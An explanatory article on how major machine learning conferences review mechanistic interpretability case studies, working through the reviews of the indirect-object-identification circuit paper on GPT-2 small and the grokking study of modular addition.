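# How reviewers at major machine learning conferences judge mechanistic interpretability case studies

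## What is a mechanistic interpretability case study, and how does a conference judge one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's parameters until it performs well, but how the network does so usually remains unknown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding out into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, the researcher needs either a better hypothesis or a better way of dividing the network. The paper defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal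 with it.

A case study applies those steps in detail to one behaviour in one or a few models. Authors submit such papers mainly to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In machine learning, conferences largely fill the role that journals have in other sciences, and acceptance at one of these three counts towards jobs, tenure and grants.

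### One sentence taken apart

Given the words "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it is the subject of the field's best-known circuit paper. The numbers in this example are invented.

The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. If the right answer, "Anna", scores 15 and the wrong one, "Tom", scores 12, the logit difference is 3. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so "Anna" is about 20 times as probable as "Tom" ($e^3 \approx 20$).

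Language models of this kind are transformers, in which attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. To produce "Anna" at the end of the sentence, the model has to bring the name forward from the beginning, so some of the heads must be involved. Even a small language model has a hundred or more heads.

Researchers can use ablation to find out which heads matter. They remove a head's contribution, for example by replacing its output with its average over many other sentences, and run the model again. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.5, the head mattered. If it falls only to 2.9, either the head did little or another head compensated for its removal.

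Activation patching needs a second sentence: "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "Tom", and the score of "Anna" minus the score of "Tom" is −3. The researcher runs the model on this second sentence but overwrites the activation of one head (the numbers it puts out) with the value it had on the first. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching a component $k$ as

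$$\Delta_F(k) = F(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})) - F(M(x_{\text{corr}}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the second ("corrupted") sentence and $F$ is the metric, in this case the logit difference. If patching moves the logit difference from −3 to −1, the effect is 2. The two sentences lie 6 apart, so this one head restores a third of the gap.

After many such tests, the researcher proposes a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. To check a circuit of, say, twelve heads, the researcher ablates everything else. If the twelve heads alone still give a logit difference of 2.7, compared with 3 for the full model, the circuit recovers 90% of the difference, and that percentage is one measure of its faithfulness. Lan and colleagues also require minimality, meaning that removing any component should make the circuit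 match the full model less closely, so that it contains no unnecessary components.

To explain the model's behaviour, the researcher also has to say what each of the twelve heads does. One might detect that "Tom" occurs twice, and another might copy the remaining name. This step leaves more room for judgement than identifying the heads, though the measurements leave some too. Lan and colleagues point out that a badly chosen corrupted sentence can push the model's activations outside their normal range, and that changing the metric can change how the components rank by importance. For example, if a head adds 2 to the scores of both "Anna" and "Tom", the logit difference stays at 3. The head has no effect by that metric, even though it makes both names more probable relative to every other word in the vocabulary.

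The IOI example is a circuit analysis of a trained language model. Somebody built the model for general use, the behaviour was there already, and the researcher explains a small corner of a large system. A toy-model study begins from the other end. The researchers invent an artificial task and train a small network on it so that they can analyse the whole thing. A favourite task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. People might do such sums with simple carries. A small transformer, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, had instead learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, in effect treating numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. (The same task underlies the best-known study of grokking, a network's sudden late shift from memorising to generalising.)

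Researchers can test a toy model on every possible input. Addition modulo 100 has only 10,000 input pairs, whereas nobody can test every sentence in which one person gives something to another. But nobody needs a transformer to do modular addition. Reviewers are therefore likely to ask whether a circuit paper's explanation is right and complete, and whether a toy-model paper's explanation matters for anything else.

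### From submission to decision at ICLR

ICLR reviews more openly than the other two conferences, so it has the fullest record. For its 2026 round, authors submitted anonymous papers by 24 September 2025, with at most nine pages of main text. Appendices could be any length, but reviewers did not have to read them. This probably hurts case studies more than most papers, because dozens of separate ablations and patching runs rarely fit in nine pages.

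An area chair, a senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, oversees the reviewing of each submission. ICLR's software assigned three reviewers to each paper, and its instructions to senior area chairs required the area chair to add a fourth by hand. Every paper needed at least three good reviews.

ICLR's reviewer guide reduces the task to deciding whether a paper brings "sufficient value to the community" and adds new knowledge. Reviewers summarise the claims, list strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two main reasons, and ask the authors questions. They also give numerical scores, which Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a third-party compilation of the public data, lists as an overall rating, the reviewer's confidence, and scores for soundness, contribution and presentation.

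ICLR published the reviews on 11 November, without the reviewers' names, on OpenReview, the website that hosts the whole process. Authors then had about three weeks for their rebuttal. They could post as many replies as they liked and upload a revised paper, with the limit now ten pages, although reviewers and area chairs could ignore changes that departed too far from the original. Reviewers may ask for extra experiments during the rebuttal if these are limited in scope and validate results already in the paper. Running the same analysis on a second model might just qualify. A request to explain a second behaviour would be hard to defend under this rule, because for a case study it amounts to asking for another paper.

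After the public discussion, the reviewers and the area chair confer in private, and the area chair writes a meta-review that recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare these recommendations across area chairs and take the hard cases to the program chairs, who run the conference. ICLR has explained that area chairs must weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment, so scores alone do not decide the outcome. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* gives a mean rating of 6.44 for accepted papers at ICLR 2024 and 4.73 for rejected ones, but at least one paper was accepted with an average of 3.6 and at least one was rejected with an average of 8.

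When decisions go out, ICLR reveals the authors' names and leaves every submission online with its reviews, including the rejected and withdrawn ones. Authors cannot delete a paper after the submission deadline. Readers can therefore use the reviews to study why case studies fail.

The 2026 scores, however, provide little evidence of whether a rebuttal changed a reviewer's mind. In the middle of the discussion period, someone exploited OpenReview's software to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR (2026) explained in its retrospective that it had returned all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, frozen the discussion and given each paper a new area chair, who had to infer where the discussion would have led.

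According to the same retrospective, ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers rejected 779 without full review for breaking rules ("desk rejection"), and authors withdrew 5,042, many of them presumably after seeing poor reviews. That left 13,763 papers with a decision, of which ICLR accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. (The desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 59 more than the total, and ICLR does not explain the discrepancy.) The official acceptance rate of 27.4% is the share of all valid submissions, including withdrawn ones, that were accepted. Among papers that stayed until a decision, the rate was 38.9%, which better reflects the odds for a paper that survives its reviews. Both rates cover machine learning as a whole, and ICLR gives no separate rate for interpretability.

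The volume of submissions also affects how well reviewers judge papers. In 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. A year earlier, ICLR had handled 11,603 submissions and accepted 32% of them, according to its fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). For the 2027 round, Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions in a social media post. ICLR's call for papers scheduled that round's private discussion for 19 November to 16 December 2026, with final decisions due on the last day. The organisers of that round worry publicly about a shortage of experts. When defending new limits on submissions, ICLR noted that researchers at the start of their careers may not be able to spot common mistakes in experimental design. A circuit analysis depends on rather specialised experimental design, so a reviewer from another area of machine learning is badly placed to check it.

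### Where NeurIPS and ICML differ

All three conferences follow the same overall sequence, but they differ in what authors can do after reading their reviews, which matters for case studies. NeurIPS (2026) does not let authors revise the paper during the response period. They can reply in up to 10,000 characters of text per review and report new results there, but the decision is still based on the original submission. If reviewers want a random control, for example, authors can add it to the paper at ICLR but can only describe it in their reply at NeurIPS. NeurIPS authors do see the area chair's meta-review before they reply, so they know which objections matter most.

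At ICML, the discussion has three turns (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up) of at most 5,000 characters each. Reviewers give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4.

Conferences also differ in which reviews they make public. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. Few people have much reason to publicize a rejection, so the public reviews from these two conferences are mostly of accepted papers. Those reviews still contain objections, but readers can't learn from them which objections led to rejection.

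### Why the usual criteria fit badly

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and includes a table showing that it beats earlier methods on a shared benchmark. Reviewers can disagree about how much that matters, but they know which results to check. Case studies often propose no method and report no benchmark improvement. Their explanations also usually can't be checked against a known right answer, the way a model's predictions can be checked against test labels. For example, nobody has a list of the attention heads that really perform indirect object identification (IOI).

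Under the written guidelines, none of this counts against a case study. ICLR's reviewer guide states that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not in itself grounds for rejection. NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and ICML's form has nearly the same sentence. A reviewer who marks down a circuit analysis merely for lacking a new algorithm violates the instructions of at least two of the conferences.

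The surrounding material is less favorable to case studies. ICLR's guide includes two model reviews, both of papers on new algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The reviewers ask for tests in more domains, more runs and fairer comparisons with rival algorithms, which are sensible requests for a paper that offers a tool to other people. A reviewer who approaches a case study the same way will ask for more tasks, models and baselines, whether or not the paper claimed anything about other tasks and models. NeurIPS has authors choose among five types of contribution (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, negative results) and adjusts its criteria to the type. None of these is specifically for detailed studies of a single system, so most case studies are presumably submitted as "general". For that type, the questions about significance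 include whether the paper handles a difficult task better than previous work and whether it demonstrably advances understanding. The second question suits a case study much better, so the reviewer's judgment depends a lot on which one they emphasize.

The organisers of ICLR 2027 divide all reviewing into two judgements: correctness, which they call "mostly objective", and significance, which they call "entirely subjective". For a case study even correctness is hard to pin down. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. Both looked credible. A third paper later found that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them incomparable. They also cite work arguing that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well, in which case high faithfulness would not single out one explanation.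 Lan and colleagues are arguing for a new reviewing platform and have a reason to paint the present state of things as disorderly, but the contradictory pair is a concrete case, and the reviewers of those two papers had no agreed standard that would have exposed the conflict. (How often reviewers disagree among themselves about the same paper is a separate matter.)

The field's habits add to the poor fit. Much early work in mechanistic interpretability appeared on research groups' websites and on forums such as LessWrong, without conference review. Lan and colleagues credit open online communities, including Discord servers, with driving many of the field's advances, and note that people often debate there whether a result holds up. This criticism can be quick and expert, but it is scattered and is lost if a thread is deleted. Researchers who learned in these communities might consider a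 careful write-up of one behaviour finished work, but a reviewer used to benchmark tables doesn't expect a paper like that.

This history also makes it unclear what a new paper has to compare itself with. ICLR does not require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints, and there is, if anything, less reason to require comparison with an analysis posted on a forum. NeurIPS does not distinguish between preprints and published papers when deciding what counts as prior work. Omitting a comparison with a preprint can therefore be excusable at ICLR but a legitimate objection at NeurIPS.

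## What did ICLR reviewers object to in the indirect-object-identification paper?

Five researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, submitted the IOI circuit paper to ICLR in September 2022, and ICLR accepted it for its 2023 conference. One reviewer asked which behaviour the researchers had explained. Understanding why this question mattered requires some detail about the paper's argument.

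In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with random choices from 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

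### A three-step algorithm in 26 heads

According to the paper, the model in effect lists the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In the sentence about the shop, the names are Anna, Tom and Tom, so the model removes Tom and outputs Anna.

The authors looked for the heads responsible by starting at the output and working backwards. Ordinary activation patching would have made the results harder to interpret, because it measures a head's own contribution together with the responses of later heads. So they devised path patching, which changes a head's output only along a chosen route (say, straight to the output) while all the other heads keep their original values. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no repeated name to strike out.

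In the first search, three heads stood out because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name and checked whether it was among the five words the head then promoted most. For each of the three heads, it was among them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these the Name Mover Heads.

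But why do the Name Movers attend to Anna rather than Tom? Patching the routes into them turned up four more heads, which read the second "Tom" and steer the Name Movers away from the first. The authors named them S-Inhibition Heads, S being the subject of the last clause. These heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position, and the authors separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where one signal was intact and the other scrambled or reversed. A simple sum described the results well:

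$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name signal, with 0 for a random name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "Tom" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Anna". This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because a list of important heads would fit many explanations, whereas this experiment reversed the model's answer by changing two specific pieces of information.

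The position signal comes from heads further back, and by the end the authors had sorted 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the proposed algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | notice that a name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2 | pass information about a word to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | detect the repetition by a second route, using the Previous Token Heads |
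| S-Inhibition | 4 | steer attention away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | take over if the Name Movers are removed |

Nobody would have predicted the last two classes, the Negative Name Movers and the Backup Name Movers. The authors guess that the Negative Name Movers make the model less confident, so that wrong answers add less to its training loss. They found the backups when they removed all three Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the task. They classed the eight strongest of these heads as Backup Name Movers, although only four behave much like the originals.

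The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in the model. The paper reports 1.1% because the authors count each head separately at every word position and include it only at the positions where it performs its function in the circuit. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one makes the circuit sound much more selective.

### Three criteria, with mixed results

The paper tests a circuit $C$ by ablating every head outside it and measuring the average logit difference that remains, $F(C)$. The full model's average logit difference, $F(M)$, is 3.56. The paper defines three criteria, and the second and third go well beyond the faithfulness check that a simple circuit analysis would include.

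Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference.

The backup heads show why this is not enough. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits for the same job and either would do. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score for half an explanation. The authors therefore added completeness: the circuit and the model should stay alike when both lose the same heads. They measured any mismatch with an incompleteness score,

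$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

which has to stay low whichever subset $K$ of the circuit they remove from both. In the example with two circuits, removing the known one leaves $C$ with nothing, while the model carries on with the other, and the score is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the authors had to sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small scores. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time to maximize the score, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09. This is 87% of the model's logit difference, coincidentally the same percentage as for faithfulness. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the authors could not say what they had in common. The circuit clearly fails this test. The paper acknowledges "remaining gaps in our understanding" in its abstract and concedes in its introduction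 that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

To test minimality, the authors tried to find, for each head, a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. Two of the backup heads barely passed, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores the direction of the change. After the authors removed two of the three Name Movers, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counted as evidence that the head belonged in the circuit.

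The authors also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, leaving out the backups, the negative heads and some of the less clear-cut ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it did better on the most commonly reported measure. On completeness, the full circuit held up when heads were removed at random or by class and the simpler one did not, though the greedy search broke both about equally badly.

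All these results depend on the method of ablating a head, which the authors at first got wrong. They say that in earlier versions of the work they replaced the head's output with its average over other IOI sentences from the same template. This removed information about which name is repeated but preserved the fact that a name is repeated, since every IOI sentence repeats one. The ablated heads therefore still supplied part of the answer, and removing the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads seemed to do little harm. The authors fixed this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. A reviewer who saw only the earlier numbers would have had trouble spotting the mistake, because the numbers don't look wrong.

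Finally, the authors used the explanation to predict a failure. If the model works by excluding repeated names, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors: "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna had a good day. Tom gave a drink to". On such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% without the extra sentence, and the average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated Tom instead of Anna, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

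The authors pointed out that anyone could have found such sentences by experimenting with the model, and one of them had found these after about an hour's thought. The model's accuracy on these sentences seems more important. A model that followed the three steps exactly would strike out both names, have nothing left to output, and presumably choose between them almost at random. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name more than three times out of four. The test therefore confirms that repetition matters a great deal, but it also suggests that the model has another way of telling the two names apart that the three steps omit. The authors noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Anna" too, and acknowledged that their analysis did not cover this.

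### "Mary", or "Mary" rather than "John"?

An anonymous reviewer, identified on OpenReview as jy1a, posted a critical official review and then a critical response to the authors' rebuttal. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher who helped the authors with their rebuttals, later described the exchange. Because he took part and wrote partly from memory, his summary is no substitute for the reviews themselves. But he judged the reviewer's points correct, called both texts impressive, and said the episode had improved his opinion of academic peer review. This praise is more credible because Chan was on the authors' side and had little reason to invent it.

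The first objection concerned the definition of the task. As Chan recalls, the authors had originally defined the task as supplying the word "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives somebody a drink. But they measured whether the model scores "Mary" above "John", which it can do without completing the sentence with "Mary". Suppose "the" scores 17, "Mary" 15 and "John" 12. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3, a comfortable success, but the model's most likely next word is "the".

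GPT-2 small fairly often ranks the right name above the wrong one but predicts some other word. Wang and colleagues report that the model prefers "Mary" to "John" 99.3% of the time, but that the right name has an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, scores an answer by whether it is the expected next word and reports an accuracy of roughly 80%. The two sets of prompts may differ, so one shouldn't subtract one percentage from the other. Still, a model that is nearly perfect by the first definition fails about a fifth of the time by the second, and a reader who took Wang and colleagues' wording literally would credit them with explaining the harder behaviour.

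The ablation method strengthens the objection. Replacing a head's output with its average removes whatever varies between sentences and keeps whatever stays the same, which the authors say can include the fact that the head is outputting *a name*. So when they switched off everything outside the circuit, the switched-off heads could still push the model towards names in general, and the circuit only had to choose between names. The experiments thus support a claim about how GPT-2 small chooses Mary over John, but they don't test how it comes to say a name in the first place. The reviewer's complaint was about one sentence of the introduction, but it wasn't pedantic, because that sentence misdescribed what the experiments could show.

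### Right on average

In response to the rebuttal, jy1a raised a second objection, to the use of the *mean* logit difference. To compute the faithfulness gap, the authors average the logit difference over all sentences for the model and for the circuit, then subtract one average from the other. If the circuit's logit difference is far too high on some sentences and far too low on others, these errors can cancel.

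Here is an invented case with four prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Absolute gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

By the paper's criterion this circuit is perfectly faithful: both means are 3.5, so the gap is 0 and the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. Yet it is wrong by at least 3 on every prompt, and on the third it picks the wrong name. The alternative is to take the gap on each prompt first and average afterwards:

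$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\bigl|\,f(M(X)) - f(C(X))\,\bigr|$$

where $f$ is the logit difference on a single prompt $X$. This mean absolute difference is 4, which is more than the logit difference the circuit was supposed to explain. It can never be smaller than the gap between the means, so the 0.46 in the paper is a floor for it, and the true figure could be much higher.

How much higher depends partly on how much the model's answers vary. The authors have said that the standard deviation of the logit difference is about 40% of its mean, or roughly 1.4, and that they have no good hypothesis for the variation. A "circuit" that produced the mean logit difference, 3.56, for every sentence would have a perfect faithfulness score but explain none of the differences between sentences. If the model's values follow a bell curve, that circuit's mean absolute error would be about 1.1, nearly a third of the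 mean logit difference. Chan reports that the real circuit does poorly on mean absolute error and concludes that it is probably overfitted to the metric the authors used.

Even so, Chan defends the mean as the correct metric for this paper. He argues that the authors wanted to explain why the model does well at the task, and that variation between sentences is largely noise for that purpose. Requiring an explanation to capture all of the variation would be absurd, because one would also have to explain why the outputs of a network with random, untrained parameters vary from sentence to sentence, although that network is doing nothing interesting. But he adds that the choice depends on what the explanation is for, since someone who wants to know when a model will fail cannot treat its failures as noise.

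That qualification weakens the claim considerably. People usually want to look inside a model because its average behaviour is already easy to measure from outside. Wang and colleagues motivate the field partly by the hope of predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and fixing its errors, and for both it matters whether an explanation is right about the individual case. The mean does support a more modest claim, that these heads together produce most of the model's average preference for the right name. The reviewer was right to ask for more evidence before accepting an account of how the model handles each sentence.

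One of the authors has since conceded much the same thing. In reply to a reader's question, Variengien wrote that the circuit is incomplete in this respect, since it cannot explain the full distribution of the model's outputs. He gave an example of what might be missing. The templates are filled at random, so some sentences have a person giving away a bone. "A dog" is then a plausible recipient, and parts of the model that deal with the meaning of the object may interfere with the name-copying heads. With a kiss, a human name is likelier. The authors only ever looked at averages over all such sentences, and they suspect that each template uses a slightly different circuit. (Later papers fought over how to calculate faithfulness scores in general, and this dispute was an early instance.)

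### Stronger limitations, weaker claims

Chan also quotes a comment that he attributes to the program chairs. It lists two major concerns among the reviewers, the thin section on limitations and a few overstated or poorly supported claims. Its writer asks the authors for "a stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and substantial rewriting. The comment may instead come from an area chair's meta-review. It reads like one, and ICLR's *Area Chair Guide* for that year advised area chairs to list the reviewers' points in their meta-reviews.

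The comment does not single out any claim, but it may be about the last sentence of the abstract, where the authors say their work provides evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. As they point out in their discussion, GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models even in 2022. They had also taken a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads that directly influence the output did not attend to the two names at all. The success in GPT-2 small is some evidence about large models, but the early results from GPT-2 medium were not encouraging.

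The request about limitations is easier to assess, because a version of the paper dated 1 November 2022 has a limitations passage that readers can compare with what the authors knew. In it, they admit that they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads or the role of the MLPs, the layers between the attention layers that process each word position separately. The second gap is large. The authors left all the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model now preferred the wrong name. An explanation based only on attention heads therefore leaves out parts of the model that the behaviour depends on.

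In an informal companion piece, the authors were franker than in the paper. They called their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the drunk who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They had picked a task they expected to succeed at, and they warned that it was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general. In the paper, they wrote more mildly that the task is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". They could have met the request for a more critical discussion largely by moving what they had already written into the paper. That would have taken some space and perhaps made the paper less impressive, but it would have required no new experiments.

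Chan's summary contains no complaint that the paper covered only one behaviour or only one small model, though a reviewer may still have made one. The best-documented objections to the field's best-known case study are about the accuracy of its claims and its metric, and ICLR accepted the paper even though its scope was as narrow as that of almost any case study.

### Which changes can reviewers take credit for?

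*Interpretability in the Wild* has two versions of its abstract. The one on ICLR's website describes a circuit of 28 heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning". The version of 1 November describes 26 heads and does not mention logical reasoning. These changes might look like the result of peer review, and the second would surely have pleased a reviewer who objected to overstatement.

The reviewers did not cause the deletion. ICLR set the deadline for papers at 28 September 2022 and scheduled the release of reviews for the night of 4 to 5 November, so the shorter claim was in writing three or four days before the authors could read any official review. Most likely the abstract with 28 heads is the one they submitted in September, and the website was never updated. The old text also appears in a 2022 NeurIPS workshop listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* and in an index of conference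 proceedings that lists the published paper as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023). The opposite order, with two heads added after review, is hard to believe, because the authors would also have added a claim about logical reasoning just when reviewers were telling them to claim less. Even in that case, the reviewers would not have caused a deletion.

The version of 1 November also contains the corrected ablation. It uses the sentences with three unrelated names and explains why averages over ordinary IOI sentences would leave too much information in place. The authors had therefore fixed that mistake before the reviews came out.

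Chan says the reviewer attacked the paper's definition of the task. The version of 1 November still has the wording he describes: the sentence "should be completed with 'Mary'", and the task is to predict the right name as the final word. The comparison with the wrong name appears only a few lines later, as one of two ways to measure performance. This wording was still there just before the reviews appeared, which fits Chan's account that the authors clarified the definition late in the process, thanks to a critical reviewer. Chan also says that the review process significantly toned down other strong claims. He is the only source for this, but it agrees with what the chairs' comment asked for.

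ICLR let the authors publicly upload changes only from the release of the reviews until 18 November. Area chairs' meta-reviews were due on 12 December and decisions in January. If the comment Chan quotes was a meta-review, its request for substantial rewriting came after the revision period had closed and could affect only the final published version. Reviewers would not normally have checked that version.

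Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, whom the authors thank for feedback, guesses that the paper "suffered somewhat from trying to conform to peer review". He counts it among his favourites of 2022 and has said that it substantially influenced his research, but he did not find it easy to read and tends to recommend other resources to people who want to learn the techniques. The reviewers' comments are probably not the main cause of any harm, because the version that predates them is already dense, with seven classes of heads and three formal criteria in its main text and much of the evidence in appendices. If conforming to peer review did hurt the paper, the authors must have done most of it in advance, by writing for the reviewers they expected.

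### A stricter test

After the paper was finished, researchers at Redwood developed causal scrubbing, partly in response to problems they had run into with IOI. It requires a researcher to state exactly which information each connection in the circuit carries. The researcher then replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other, randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not hurt the model's performance on the task. Mean ablation is a weaker test, partly because an average keeps whatever the sentences have in common. It was also weaker partly because the paper applied it to whole heads at a given position, so a head that stayed in the circuit could still use routes missing from the explanation.

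Alexandre Variengien applied the test to the circuit in two set-ups. In the first, he kept the circuit's heads, separated by position and by the kind of input they receive from one another, and let the MLPs operate freely along every path. This matches the paper's claim fairly closely, since the paper does not explain what the MLPs do. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, compared with the 87% the paper reports for faithfulness. In the second, he also restricted the MLPs and preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, and the scrubbed model kept 22%.

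The results also varied widely from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. The scrubbed model must have scored the wrong name higher in many sentences, especially in the second set-up. jy1a's objection to averages was about this kind of failure.

Chan reads these results as a sign that the circuit is incomplete in important ways. He thinks it unfair to hold them against the original paper, because causal scrubbing did not exist when the authors ran their experiments and grew out of what they learned from those experiments. Reviewers could not have asked for causal scrubbing in November 2022, but they could see the greedy search results, which included a handful of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model quite differently. The authors had reported this result and left investigating those heads to future work.

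## When do reviewers accept a study of a toy model?

ICLR, which accepted the IOI paper, also accepted a study of a network that can only add two numbers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a transformer with one layer and four attention heads. ICLR labelled it "notable top 25%" and gave it an oral presentation, so the model's size evidently did not count heavily against the paper.

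The network adds modulo 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It was trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Little seemed to change for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). Then, around epoch 10,000, accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%.

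Power and others had first reported this delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022, in small transformers trained on similar tasks. It also puzzled people with no particular interest in circuits. One proposed explanation was that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises.

### Addition by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock face, where each hour takes up 30°. To add 9 and 5, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. Because a full turn ends where it started, 9 + 5 = 2 without a separate step for the carry.

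The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which it can simply look up for every input. It then combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which correspond to an angle of 60°. To choose the answer, the network scores every candidate $c$ by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle of $c$. Candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

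Neighbouring numbers on a dial of 113 are only about 3.2° apart, so at a single frequency the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoids these near-ties by using five frequencies at once. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/113$, and the network analysed in most detail used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2 each.

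A neural network can easily look up cosines and add scores. Multiplying a cosine of $a$ by a cosine of $b$ is harder, and the network does it approximately, in its attention heads and the 512 neurons of its MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of these neurons behave much like short formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

### Removing everything else

Periodic patterns in the weights suggested this algorithm. To test whether the network depends on it, the researchers made various replacements and ablations and measured the resulting loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce.

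| Change to the trained network | Loss on the task |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP that carry those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the ten directions. Keeping only what the algorithm needs improved the network's performance, presumably because the discarded part was noise. The faithfulness and completeness results for the IOI circuit were much less clear-cut.

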